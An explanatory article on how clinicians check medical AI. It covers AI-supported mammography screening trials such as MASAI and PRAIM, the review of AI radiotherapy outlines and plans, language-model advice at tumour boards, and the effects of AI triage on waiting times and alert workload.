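The main test of how many cancers a screening programme misses is its rate of interval cancers, which takes years to measure. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Counting the cancers found at screening is quicker but can mislead, because a programme can raise that number by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. This overdiagnosis leads to women being treated unnecessarily.

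Interval cancers can occur even when readers make no mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in 31% of them and nothing suspicious in the rest. A single interval cancer is therefore weak evidence of a reading error. But if researchers randomly assign women to two ways of reading, both groups should have about as many fast-growing and invisible tumours, so a clear difference in interval cancers would reflect the reading.

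European guidelines recommend double reading because a second radiologist catches some of what the first misses. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings. But many countries are short of breast radiologists, and two readers still miss many cancers. Germany's programme found only 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

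### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. They excluded 19 women from the analysis.

In the AI group, Lång and colleagues used a commercial system called Transpara to give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start but first examined the images without any marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then examined them with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

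Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found and the workload. The interval cancers followed in January 2026, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
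| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. The AI group had both the scores and the marks, so the trial can't separate their contributions to the gain.

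A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. For about nine in ten women, the trial compared reading by one radiologist with AI to reading by two radiologists. Jessie Gommers, first author on the final results, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI (*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

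The radiologists were also fairly experienced. Of the 16, 14 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A programme that let newcomers read alone might do worse, since inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often in the 2023 mammography experiment. All the images came from one model of GE machine, so the trial didn't test whether the scores hold up on other makes. Blum and colleagues found that the scores from a different product did not hold up across makes.

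### Why fewer interval cancers is not yet a reduction

The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, meaning acceptably close to it or better. Because the AI would save so much work, the trial's designers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial doesn't establish that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by that amount, although the press text that ecancer published makes that claim.

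The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of this range is below 1.20. But the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

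The AI group had 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a plausible range from 70 fewer to 28 more, based on the figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The pass was also narrow, since by the usual formula two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study was "not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

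The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but easy to overinterpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. It therefore had 65 more cancers in total (420 against 355), although random assignment should have made the totals almost equal. Some of that gap may be due to chance. The rest probably consists of cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screen or later, and perhaps some that would never have been found.

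Each of these extra cancers counts as both a cancer found and a cancer present, so it raises sensitivity even if finding it prevents no interval cancer. Adding 65 found cancers to the double-reading group would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9%, closing more than half of the gap between the groups.

Whether the women benefited depends on whether those cancers would have harmed them. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, like the one in Utrecht. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites the large share of small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but overdiagnosed cancers are also likely to be small and confined to the breast. The next screening round would be a better test, because fewer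 dangerous cancers should remain if AI found them early. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants to follow the same women through future rounds.

Even so, MASAI is good evidence that a programme with experienced readers can drop the second reader for most mammograms without a large rise in missed cancers. Lång says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have started using AI this way.

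### AI in place of the second reader

AI can also replace the second reader on every mammogram, with people settling any disagreement. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study from 2023, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. When Kelly and colleagues simulated this arrangement on British mammograms with the Google system, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%.

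Britain is now testing both arrangements in a randomised trial called EDITH. It has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three ways of reading, which about 30 screening centres will assign at random to whole clinic days:

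- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads the mammogram, and AI then looks for cancers that person may have missed.
- AI goes first and sorts the mammograms. One person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood, much as in MASAI. A very high score always leads to arbitration.

Every mammogram will have at least one human reader. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random from those approved for the trial. A later study will compare the products on images from each make of mammography machine, and that comparison should show whether the weakness Blum and colleagues found on Philips images is common.

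University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that when a centre joins, two people will read mammograms as usual for a short time while the AI also runs. Before the number of readers falls, the centre could use this period to notice a badly set threshold, like the one that would have tripled recalls at one London service.

EDITH's first results won't show whether fewer women had missed cancers. The main outcomes are cancers found and women recalled, and the researchers hope to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, are a secondary outcome. British women wait three years between screens, so if enrolment ends in November 2028 as planned, the full count of interval cancers can't arrive before late 2031. Until then, the NHS can't assume that a rise in detection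 means a similar fall in missed cancers. In MASAI, finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women went with only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000.

By then the software will have changed too, and newer versions don't necessarily miss fewer interval cancers, the ones that matter most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system on old mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

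In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained the first European certificate for AI that reports some mammograms as normal without any radiologist looking at them. All remaining mammograms still go to at least one radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The certificate covers organised screening only, not women who come in with symptoms. It permits the practice but does not require it, and some national guidelines forbid it.

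Vara credits the certificate largely to ATMON, its monitoring system, which returns a site to full human reading if signals such as the recall rate move outside set limits. The company's announcement doesn't include those limits, the threshold for calling a mammogram normal, the share of mammograms the AI will clear or the number of cancers it is likely to miss.

The best published figures come from PRAIM, the German study that Vara cites as its main evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Stefan Bunk is a co-founder of Vara. The AI gave each mammogram a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers used older German mammograms to set a threshold that would label about 60% as normal. In practice, the AI labelled 262,055 (56.7%) as normal.

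Radiologists read these mammograms anyway and found 45 of the 2,881 cancers that screening found in the study. If the AI had cleared the mammograms alone, it would have missed those 45 cancers, which is 1.6% of the total, or one for every 5,800 mammograms it cleared. To find them, the radiologists recalled 3,067 women, nearly all of whom did not have cancer. For every 100,000 women screened, the AI alone would have missed about ten cancers and spared about 650 women a false alarm.

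Skipping the mammograms labelled normal would save radiologists less than 56.7% of their reading time, because they already read these mammograms faster than the others. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each one labelled normal and 67 seconds on each of the others, so the saving would be about 43%.

The Next Web objects that PRAIM tested AI as a support for radiologists, not AI working alone. The objection is correct but less damaging than it sounds, because radiologists also read the mammograms that the AI would have cleared. The study could therefore count 45 cancers that would have gone unnoticed until later if the AI had worked alone.

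A more serious worry is that 45 may be too low. The label "normal" could have made radiologists less careful, and half of their readings of these mammograms took 16 seconds or less. When at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, they found one cancer per 7,700 mammograms labelled normal. When neither did, they found one per 4,300. Automation bias could explain the difference, but the comparison is based on only 20 and 25 cancers, the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and those who used it recalled a slightly larger share of these women. If the higher rate is correct, the AI would miss about 13 cancers per 100,000 women screened instead of ten.

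PRAIM also couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they no longer read the easy mammograms. Cancer would be more than twice as common among the remaining ones, at about 14 per 1,000, which might keep readers more alert or make them recall more women. Eisemann and colleagues had not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers.

The number of cancers missed depends heavily on how much the AI clears. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which radiologists would have read only those the AI rated high-risk. Setting that beside PRAIM and the comparison of two software versions gives a rough idea of the tradeoff:

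| AI system | Reading avoided | Cancers found at screening that the AI would miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vara, in Germany | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Commercial system, in Norway | About 70% | 2.7% |
| Ten-point score, newer version, clearing scores 1–9 | About 90% | 6.5% |
| Ten-point score, older version, clearing scores 1–9 | About 90% | 12.9% |

The systems and patients differ, and no trial has used any of these rules to clear women. Still, clearing 90% of mammograms would miss at least four times as many cancers as clearing 57%. The last two rows show how much the single reader in MASAI mattered. Lång and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, 87–90% of the cancers found by screening received a score of 10 from the software version they used. If that held in the trial, the radiologists who read alone were responsible for finding more than one cancer in ten.

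### AI as a check on the radiologist

PRAIM also used AI to check radiologists' work. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. About 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 15% of all the women recalled in the study.

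The clinicians rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up will show how often they were right. If many of those women later turn out to have cancer, that would be the clearest evidence yet from real screening against clinician review.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women without increasing recalls. This estimate needs more caution than MASAI's because the women were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for the mammograms labelled normal and went back to their old software for the difficult ones. The researchers used statistical weighting to correct for this. Before the correction, the rates were much closer, at 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. Cancers in situ rose especially sharply, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which again raises the possibility of overdiagnosis.

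Vara's viewer shows no label or alert when the AI is unsure about a mammogram. Other researchers want to tell the radiologist when the AI is unsure. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a three-zone display presented at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The first zone covers cases where the AI's suspicion of cancer is reliable, and the second covers those where its all-clear is reliable. The third signals that radiologists should rely on their own judgment.

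Sensitivity was 95% with the display (Hall's summary gives 93%), 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. These gains are very large, but the test set must have contained far more cancers than real screening does, because only 66.4% of the women whom readers cleared without AI were free of cancer, compared with about 99.9% in a screening programme. The display also made no significant difference to readers' overall ability to tell cancers from healthy breasts. They may simply have become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious, which could mean many more recalls in a real programme.

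The instruction to rely on one's own judgment needs testing too. In the simulated trial of acute respiratory failure, clinicians missed more conditions when the software withheld a doubtful prediction. A zone marked "uncertain" might avoid that problem because it is more explicit than a missing prediction. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says the display needs to be tested in larger studies with readers and validated in varied screening populations.

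### What this means for the three views

People who want a clinician to decide every case can accept MASAI's arrangement, since a radiologist read every mammogram. The 45 cancers in PRAIM are the best argument for keeping that reader, but finding them took many readings. Two radiologists read each of those mammograms, finding one cancer per 11,600 readings, while an ordinary second reader finds an extra cancer in about 2,300. A programme with too few radiologists would probably find more cancers by giving suspicious mammograms a second reading than by having anyone read the ones that AI considers clearly normal. For a programme with enough radiologists, keeping one reader for every mammogram is the safer choice for now.

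MASAI counts against the critics' strongest claim, that human review of AI is mostly symbolic, because one radiologist with AI did about as well as two without it, or better. But the critics are right that much of the safety came from decisions no individual reader made, such as where to set the threshold and who could read alone. A single reader also could not have noticed a difference of about one interval cancer per 5,000 women. Lång herself says that programmes should introduce AI only with continuous monitoring.

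Supporters of autonomous AI screening now have a certified product and a plausible estimate of how many cancers it would miss, but no trial in which AI cleared women alone. Such a trial would be difficult using MASAI's method. If AI missed ten more cancers per 100,000 women and all of them became interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would rise by only about 6%, and detecting that reliably would take roughly 2.5 million women in each group. PRAIM's method is more practical. Before a programme stops reading the mammograms that AI labels normal, its radiologists could read them for a year without seeing the label, and the programme could count the cancers they find.

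## Cancer treatment: checking AI radiotherapy plans and drug advice

Checking an AI's treatment plan is harder than checking its reading of a mammogram because, as Parsons and Rodman argue, the choice of treatment often has no single correct answer. Two good oncologists may outline the same tumour differently, and if the cancer comes back, nobody can know whether the other outline would have worked better. A clinician who disagrees with an AI's plan therefore has to work out whether it is wrong or just one of several reasonable plans.

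Some parts of a treatment do have a right answer, though. If an oncologist prescribes 60 gray (the unit of radiation dose) and the plan delivers 66, someone has made a mistake. Radiotherapy has many such details, and departments check them in stages. According to *General Aspects of Identification, Prevention, and Protection From Medical Errors*, a course can involve more than 300 steps, and the chance of a serious reportable error is below 0.2% per course when staff follow the protocols.

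### Correcting the AI's outlines

Radiotherapy planning starts with a CT scan. AI software outlines the organs near the tumour and sometimes the target, which is the tumour plus nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells. A clinician then corrects the outlines. Mistakes left in the outlines carry into the treatment plan, because the planning software aims radiation at whatever lies inside the target outline.

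Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured how much of an error clinicians remove. They studied bladder cancer, for which some hospitals adjust the plan at every session because the bladder changes shape. Software used AI outlines of the bladder and rectum to transfer the target outline from one scan to a later one. Thirteen physicians then corrected the results without knowing which algorithm had produced them. The researchers focused on places where two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm.

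On average, the physicians removed about 30% of the error. The best removed 57%, and at least one removed essentially none. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started out worse was still worse after correction. Combining the work of all 13 physicians was only slightly better, removing about 38% of the error. These were difficult spots at a single hospital, and ordinary outlines will contain smaller errors. But the result suggests a second or third reviewer adds little if everyone starts from the same wrong outline.

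Patients have some protection even when nobody notices the error, because planners add a margin around the target. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of the tested areas still received too little radiation after the physicians' corrections, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. The wider margin also exposes more healthy tissue.

Agreement between doctors is a poor test of whether an outline is right. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) had two oncologists outline 15 patients' organs by hand and later correct AI outlines for the same patients. With the AI, the overlap between the two doctors' prostate outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. But judged against an expert panel's outlines, the corrected AI versions were generally no more accurate than the hand-drawn ones for the prostate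 and rectum. The lack of improvement may matter little for these patients, because the plans built on each set of outlines all met the hospital's dose criteria.

### Checking the finished plan

Once the clinician has approved the outlines and entered the dose and margins, software works out how to aim the beams. A medical physicist reviews the resulting plan. Staff often then test it by having the machine deliver it with no patient present.

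In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues estimated how effective each of these checks could be. They determined which of 15 common checks could have caught each of 292 potentially serious incidents from two clinics, along with 30 minor ones. The physicist's review could have caught 63%, and no other check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have caught 97%. The 97% figure assumes that staff notice everything a check could reveal, though papers sometimes cite it as the share of errors that departments actually catch.

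Medical Xpress (2011) reported that the test run would have prevented almost none of the incidents, although it often takes a lot of staff time. The test shows whether the machine can deliver the plan, so a plan for the wrong target can still pass.

To find out what reviewers notice in practice, researchers plant errors in plans. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, did this with ordinary plans. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, used plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated system intended for clinics in poorer countries:

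| Plans | Reviewers | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---:|
| Ordinary | 8 physicists | 67% |
| Automated | 8 physicists | 68% |
| Automated, with a 90-item checklist | The same 8 physicists | 88% |
| Automated | 8 trainees | 53% |
| Automated, with an 18-item checklist | 6 trainees | 70% |

The checklists probably help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The physicists used theirs in the second round, after practising on ten plans, so practice may explain some of their improvement. The trainees' improvement could be due to chance. Most of the physicists complained that 90 items were too many.

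Detection rates varied widely by type of error. In the study of ordinary plans, reviewers caught a dose that differed from the prescription 92% of the time, but none of them noticed a plan based on the wrong CT scan. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which physicians reviewing each other's plans in group meetings missed 45% of planted errors.

Reviewers may also miss errors they consider someone else's job to catch. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, deleted ten slices from an AI-generated outline of a cervical cancer treatment target, leaving visible gaps. The first physicist caught half of the planted outline errors, but a software bug forced the team to restart the test. After that, no physicist noticed the gaps. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of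 5, and explained that they weren't used to being responsible for outlines. In another part of the study, a radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud, then got distracted and approved all the scans.

### When the plan fits the wrong target

The most worrying result concerns a later prototype of the same system, which outlines and plans prostate treatment automatically after a user enters the dose and margins. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) generated plans for 20 patients and entered a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both for five of them. Five physicists then reviewed the plans.

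The physicists caught most of the wrong doses (80% by the paper's total, though its separate counts come to about 70%) and raised no false alarms about dose. Two physicists never commented on margins. The other three caught all four wrong margins, but they also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct ones. If a physicist objects to nearly every plan, colleagues have little reason to act on any one objection.

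The wrong margins were hard to see because the software had planned the dose to fit them. Each plan met its goals for the undersized target it had been given, so a physicist who checked only the plan's own figures would have seen nothing wrong. Measured against the correct target, the dose reaching 98% of the prostate area fell from a median of 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required minimum of 57. Measuring margins by hand is also difficult, and redrawing them in different software produces small differences that look like errors.

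### Software that checks the outlines

Because people miss so many mistakes, researchers are also building software to check AI-drawn outlines. In *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*, Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026) tested models that reconstruct an organ's outline, so that a large difference from the original suggests a mistake. The models detected some of the simulated errors.

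Such software can make errors that a person would find absurd. *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* (Moon, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined two programs at the Mayo Clinic that selected AI outlines for human review. Of 3,968 outlines, 1,167 were empty, meaning the AI had drawn nothing where an organ should have been. Both programs passed all of them as low risk, because an empty outline has no dose to measure and a missing measurement did not count as an error.

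Empty outlines made up about 76% of everything the programs passed. A simple rule sending them to a person would have cut the share of outlines that skipped review from about 38% to 9%, so most of the apparent saving in work came from passing the worst failures without review. The records included outlines from early in the AI's training, so they don't show how often a finished product leaves out an organ. Temple and Rowbottom found gross failures extremely rare in one commercial system in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*. They think hospitals may soon be able to stop inspecting every outline if automated checks are accurate enough.

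### Language models at the tumour board

Specialists often agree on a cancer patient's treatment at a meeting called a tumour board. Researchers test language models by giving them the same cases and counting how often their answers match the board's decision. The review *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards* (2025) reports that agreement is commonly between 70% and 90% across AI systems.

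Hospitals were already comparing AI treatment advice with their own tumor boards' decisions in the 2010s, when IBM trained Watson for Oncology with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. Hospitals in other countries checked Watson's advice this way, and critics objected that it reflected the preferences of one American hospital. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

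Agreement is an imperfect measure. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* found that models agreed with a tumour board about 60–70% of the time on liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer, but noted that some disagreements may reflect local habits or facts missing from the case summary. A model can also agree often and still fail a particular group of patients. *Pancreatic tumour boards and AI decision limits* found that some ways of prompting a model looked successful overall but identified none of the pancreatic cancer patients who needed treatment before surgery.

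Asking specialists whether the advice could hurt someone is more useful than only measuring agreement with the tumor board. Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues (2026) assessed both for 300 patients in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*. Two senior board members, who didn't know which model had written each recommendation, judged that Gemini 2.5 fully agreed with the board in 81.7% of cases and gave safe advice in 83.7%. For the remaining patients, about 49, the advice was potentially risky or harmful. MedGemma, a smaller medical model, fully agreed in 57–62% of cases. The comparison was uneven because only Gemini received treatment guidelines with each case. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5.

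Some of the errors in these studies would be easy to catch. In *When AI joins the table*, a study of sarcoma cases, a model wrongly assumed that a patient had already had surgery and recommended postoperative radiotherapy. Anyone who knew the patient would notice the mistake. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* reports a subtler error. GPT-5 repeatedly suggested giving a bone-strengthening drug every six months, a schedule used for osteoporosis, but cancer patients typically receive it every 3 to 12 weeks. A busy doctor could easily miss the wrong interval because the drug and dose both look familiar.

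Models also tend to recommend too much treatment. In a case described in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, a board thought lymphoma unlikely in a patient without symptoms, so it unanimously decided to monitor the patient with MRI scans. One model instead described lymphoma that had resisted treatment and spread to the brain. In the colorectal study, MedGemma chose monitoring for fewer than half of the patients the board wanted to monitor. An oncologist who accepted such advice might never learn that the treatment was unnecessary, because a patient who did well after chemotherapy would seem to have benefited from it.

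A model can also improve a tumor board's decision. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a board decided on treatment for 17 real patients before seeing the advice of two small models. For one patient, a model flagged a missing follow-up examination, and the board changed its recommendation. Each model named the same first treatment as the board in only six or seven cases. Accepting either model's advice by default would therefore have changed many plans, but reading it after deciding was useful and carried little risk.

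### What oncology societies ask for

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its first guidance on language models in October 2025. *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* distinguishes tools for patients, tools for health professionals and systems that work in the background. ESMO warns against unsupervised use and calls for patients' tools to operate within supervised care, and for the other two kinds to undergo systematic validation and continuous monitoring. According to NCT Dresden's *Safe use of large language models in oncology* (2025), the guidance focuses on models that inform clinicians or draft text under human oversight. A hospital that wanted software to order chemotherapy by itself would therefore need further rules.

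Guberina and colleagues note that, in radiotherapy, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine says the treating oncologist should do the final review when software matches one scan to another. In its guidance on plan review, the association lists wrong doses and margins among the high-risk errors. It acknowledges that physicists often find margins very hard to check, and suggests using automated tools to check them.

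### Could layers of checks work elsewhere?

If two checks each catch 65 of 100 errors, about 12 errors will get past both when the checks miss errors independently, but 35 will when they miss the same ones, and the second check then adds nothing. Multiple checks therefore help radiotherapy departments mainly when they use different information. For example, comparing the plan with the original prescription can reveal a wrong dose, and measuring radiation during treatment can reveal a fault in delivery. Having thirteen physicians correct the same faulty outline helps much less, because they all start from the same information.

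A second language model may not be a very independent check on the first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 cancer treatment decisions. For 42.1% of the decisions, no model gave the right answer. That figure overstates the problem, because for 419 unusual colorectal cases the "right" answer was whatever the patient's own doctor had done. On questions drawn from guidelines, the share was still 35.7%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also three to five times as likely as the others to make unsafe commitments, such as recommending treatment when they should have asked for more information. Newer models may do better.

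However, a checker may only need to notice that a recommendation lacks support, which doesn't always require knowing the right answer. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) describes a separate system that labels a recommendation as supported, in need of clinical review, lacking information or unsupported. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) argues that models from different companies can expose each other's mistakes when they discuss a case.

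A hospital could make its checks on drug advice more independent by basing each one on a different source. Staff could compare the facts in the AI's answer with the patient's record, which would catch the imaginary surgery. A pharmacist or a program could compare the drug, dose and interval with established cancer regimens, which would catch the osteoporosis schedule. The board could decide before it sees the AI's recommendation, as the head and neck specialists did. None of these checks would settle whether a patient should have chemotherapy at all. Breast screening has less scope for independent checks because the second reader sees the same images as the first.

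Layers of checking take a lot of staff time. Most reviewers in the checklist study spent up to half an hour on each plan. In group meetings, physicians spend an average of 2.7 minutes per patient, or 7 if they discuss the case, according to *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*. For 40 patients, that is at least 108 minutes, or nine hours of doctors' time if five attend. Some centres can't manage a meeting every week. Drug advice could take longer to check as models improve. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) warns that errors become harder to find as answers grow more elaborate, and that clinicians may prefer to search trusted sources themselves.

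Preventing an error can cost much less than adding another reviewer. In the 2023 study, trainee oncologists caught 75% of the errors planted in the planning system's prescription form. After the developers rearranged the form, five new trainees caught all of them. The developers are now adding each hospital's usual margins as defaults, with a warning when someone changes them. If this works, physicists will have fewer wrong margins to find.

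## Triage: is there time for a clinician to check?

A physicist can spend half an hour checking a radiotherapy plan because treatment rarely has to start immediately. In triage, delay can harm the patient, so clinicians have the least time to check the cases where a check matters most. This lack of time is one reason the FDA keeps time-critical software under regulation.

The time available depends on how a hospital or patient uses the AI:

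| Use | Who sees the output | How soon they must act | What happens to a patient the AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering a radiologist's worklist | The radiologist | Within minutes for a stroke | The scan waits behind the flagged ones |
| Alerts for deterioration, such as sepsis | Nurses and the patient's doctors | Within one to three hours | Staff must notice the illness unaided |
| Ranking arrivals in an emergency department | The triage nurse | Within a few minutes | The patient sits in the waiting room |
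| Advising people at home | The patient | At once in an emergency | The patient may stay at home |

### How moving one scan up pushes another back

A worklist tool such as the Brainomix stroke software can delay a patient whose emergency it misses, even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan. Suppose each scan takes six minutes to read, and the third in the queue belongs to a woman with a brain bleed that the software has missed. Without the software, she would wait 12 minutes. If it flags three of the scans behind hers, the radiologist reads those first and she waits 30 minutes.

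Queueing theory shows how large this effect is on average. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) divides scans into three classes: known emergencies, scans the AI has flagged, and the rest, which come last. A simpler model leaves out the known emergencies. It assumes that scans arrive at random, take equally long to read on average, and go to one radiologist who finishes each before starting the next. Reordering then leaves the overall average wait unchanged, so the flagged patients' gain is the other patients' loss. If flagged scans take up a fraction *f* of the radiologist's time, unflagged patients wait 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as before. For a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and averages five minutes per scan, the average waits are:

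| Scans the AI flags | Flagged patients wait | Unflagged patients wait | All patients wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| One in eight | 4.4 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Three in eight | 5.7 minutes | 28.6 minutes | 20 minutes |

A single AI triage tool that flags few scans delays other patients only slightly. The delay grows as a hospital adds tools, and the FDA has cleared more than 87 of them, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The FDA researchers simulated brain imaging with several tools running at once. Patients with the conditions the tools were designed to detect waited much less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. Ranking the flagged scans by the urgency of each condition further shortened waits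 for the most urgent patients but lengthened them for less urgent ones.

Some products now look for many conditions. One that the FDA cleared in 2025 flags seven urgent findings on abdominal CT scans, including a blocked bowel and an inflamed pancreas, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025). It does not flag loss of blood supply to the bowel, which can kill within hours, so a patient with that condition could wait behind someone with a less urgent one.

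AI triage does help, but only when scans are waiting in a queue to be read. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,252 chest scans from one hospital, taken before and after it introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. In working hours, the average time to a first report for patients with clots fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell only from 44.8 minutes to 42.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers excluded almost a third of the original scans because their recorded times were impossible, with the report finished before the scan. The averages also combine patients whose clots the software flagged with those whose clots it missed, so longer waits for the missed patients might not show.

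Software that only sends notifications doesn't automatically move any patient down the reading list, but it also reduces reporting times less than software that reorders the list. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which reordering cut reporting times by 43.7% and notifications cut them by 7.6%.

### Ten alerts for every patient with sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that scores patients repeatedly and alerts staff when a score crosses a threshold.

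Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. It raises an alert for 16 of the 20, and also for 147 of the 980 patients without sepsis, so only about one in ten of the 163 alerts is correct. Checking them all at three minutes each would take a nurse just over eight hours, or a whole shift. These checks would not find the other four patients with sepsis, because the software raises no alert for them.

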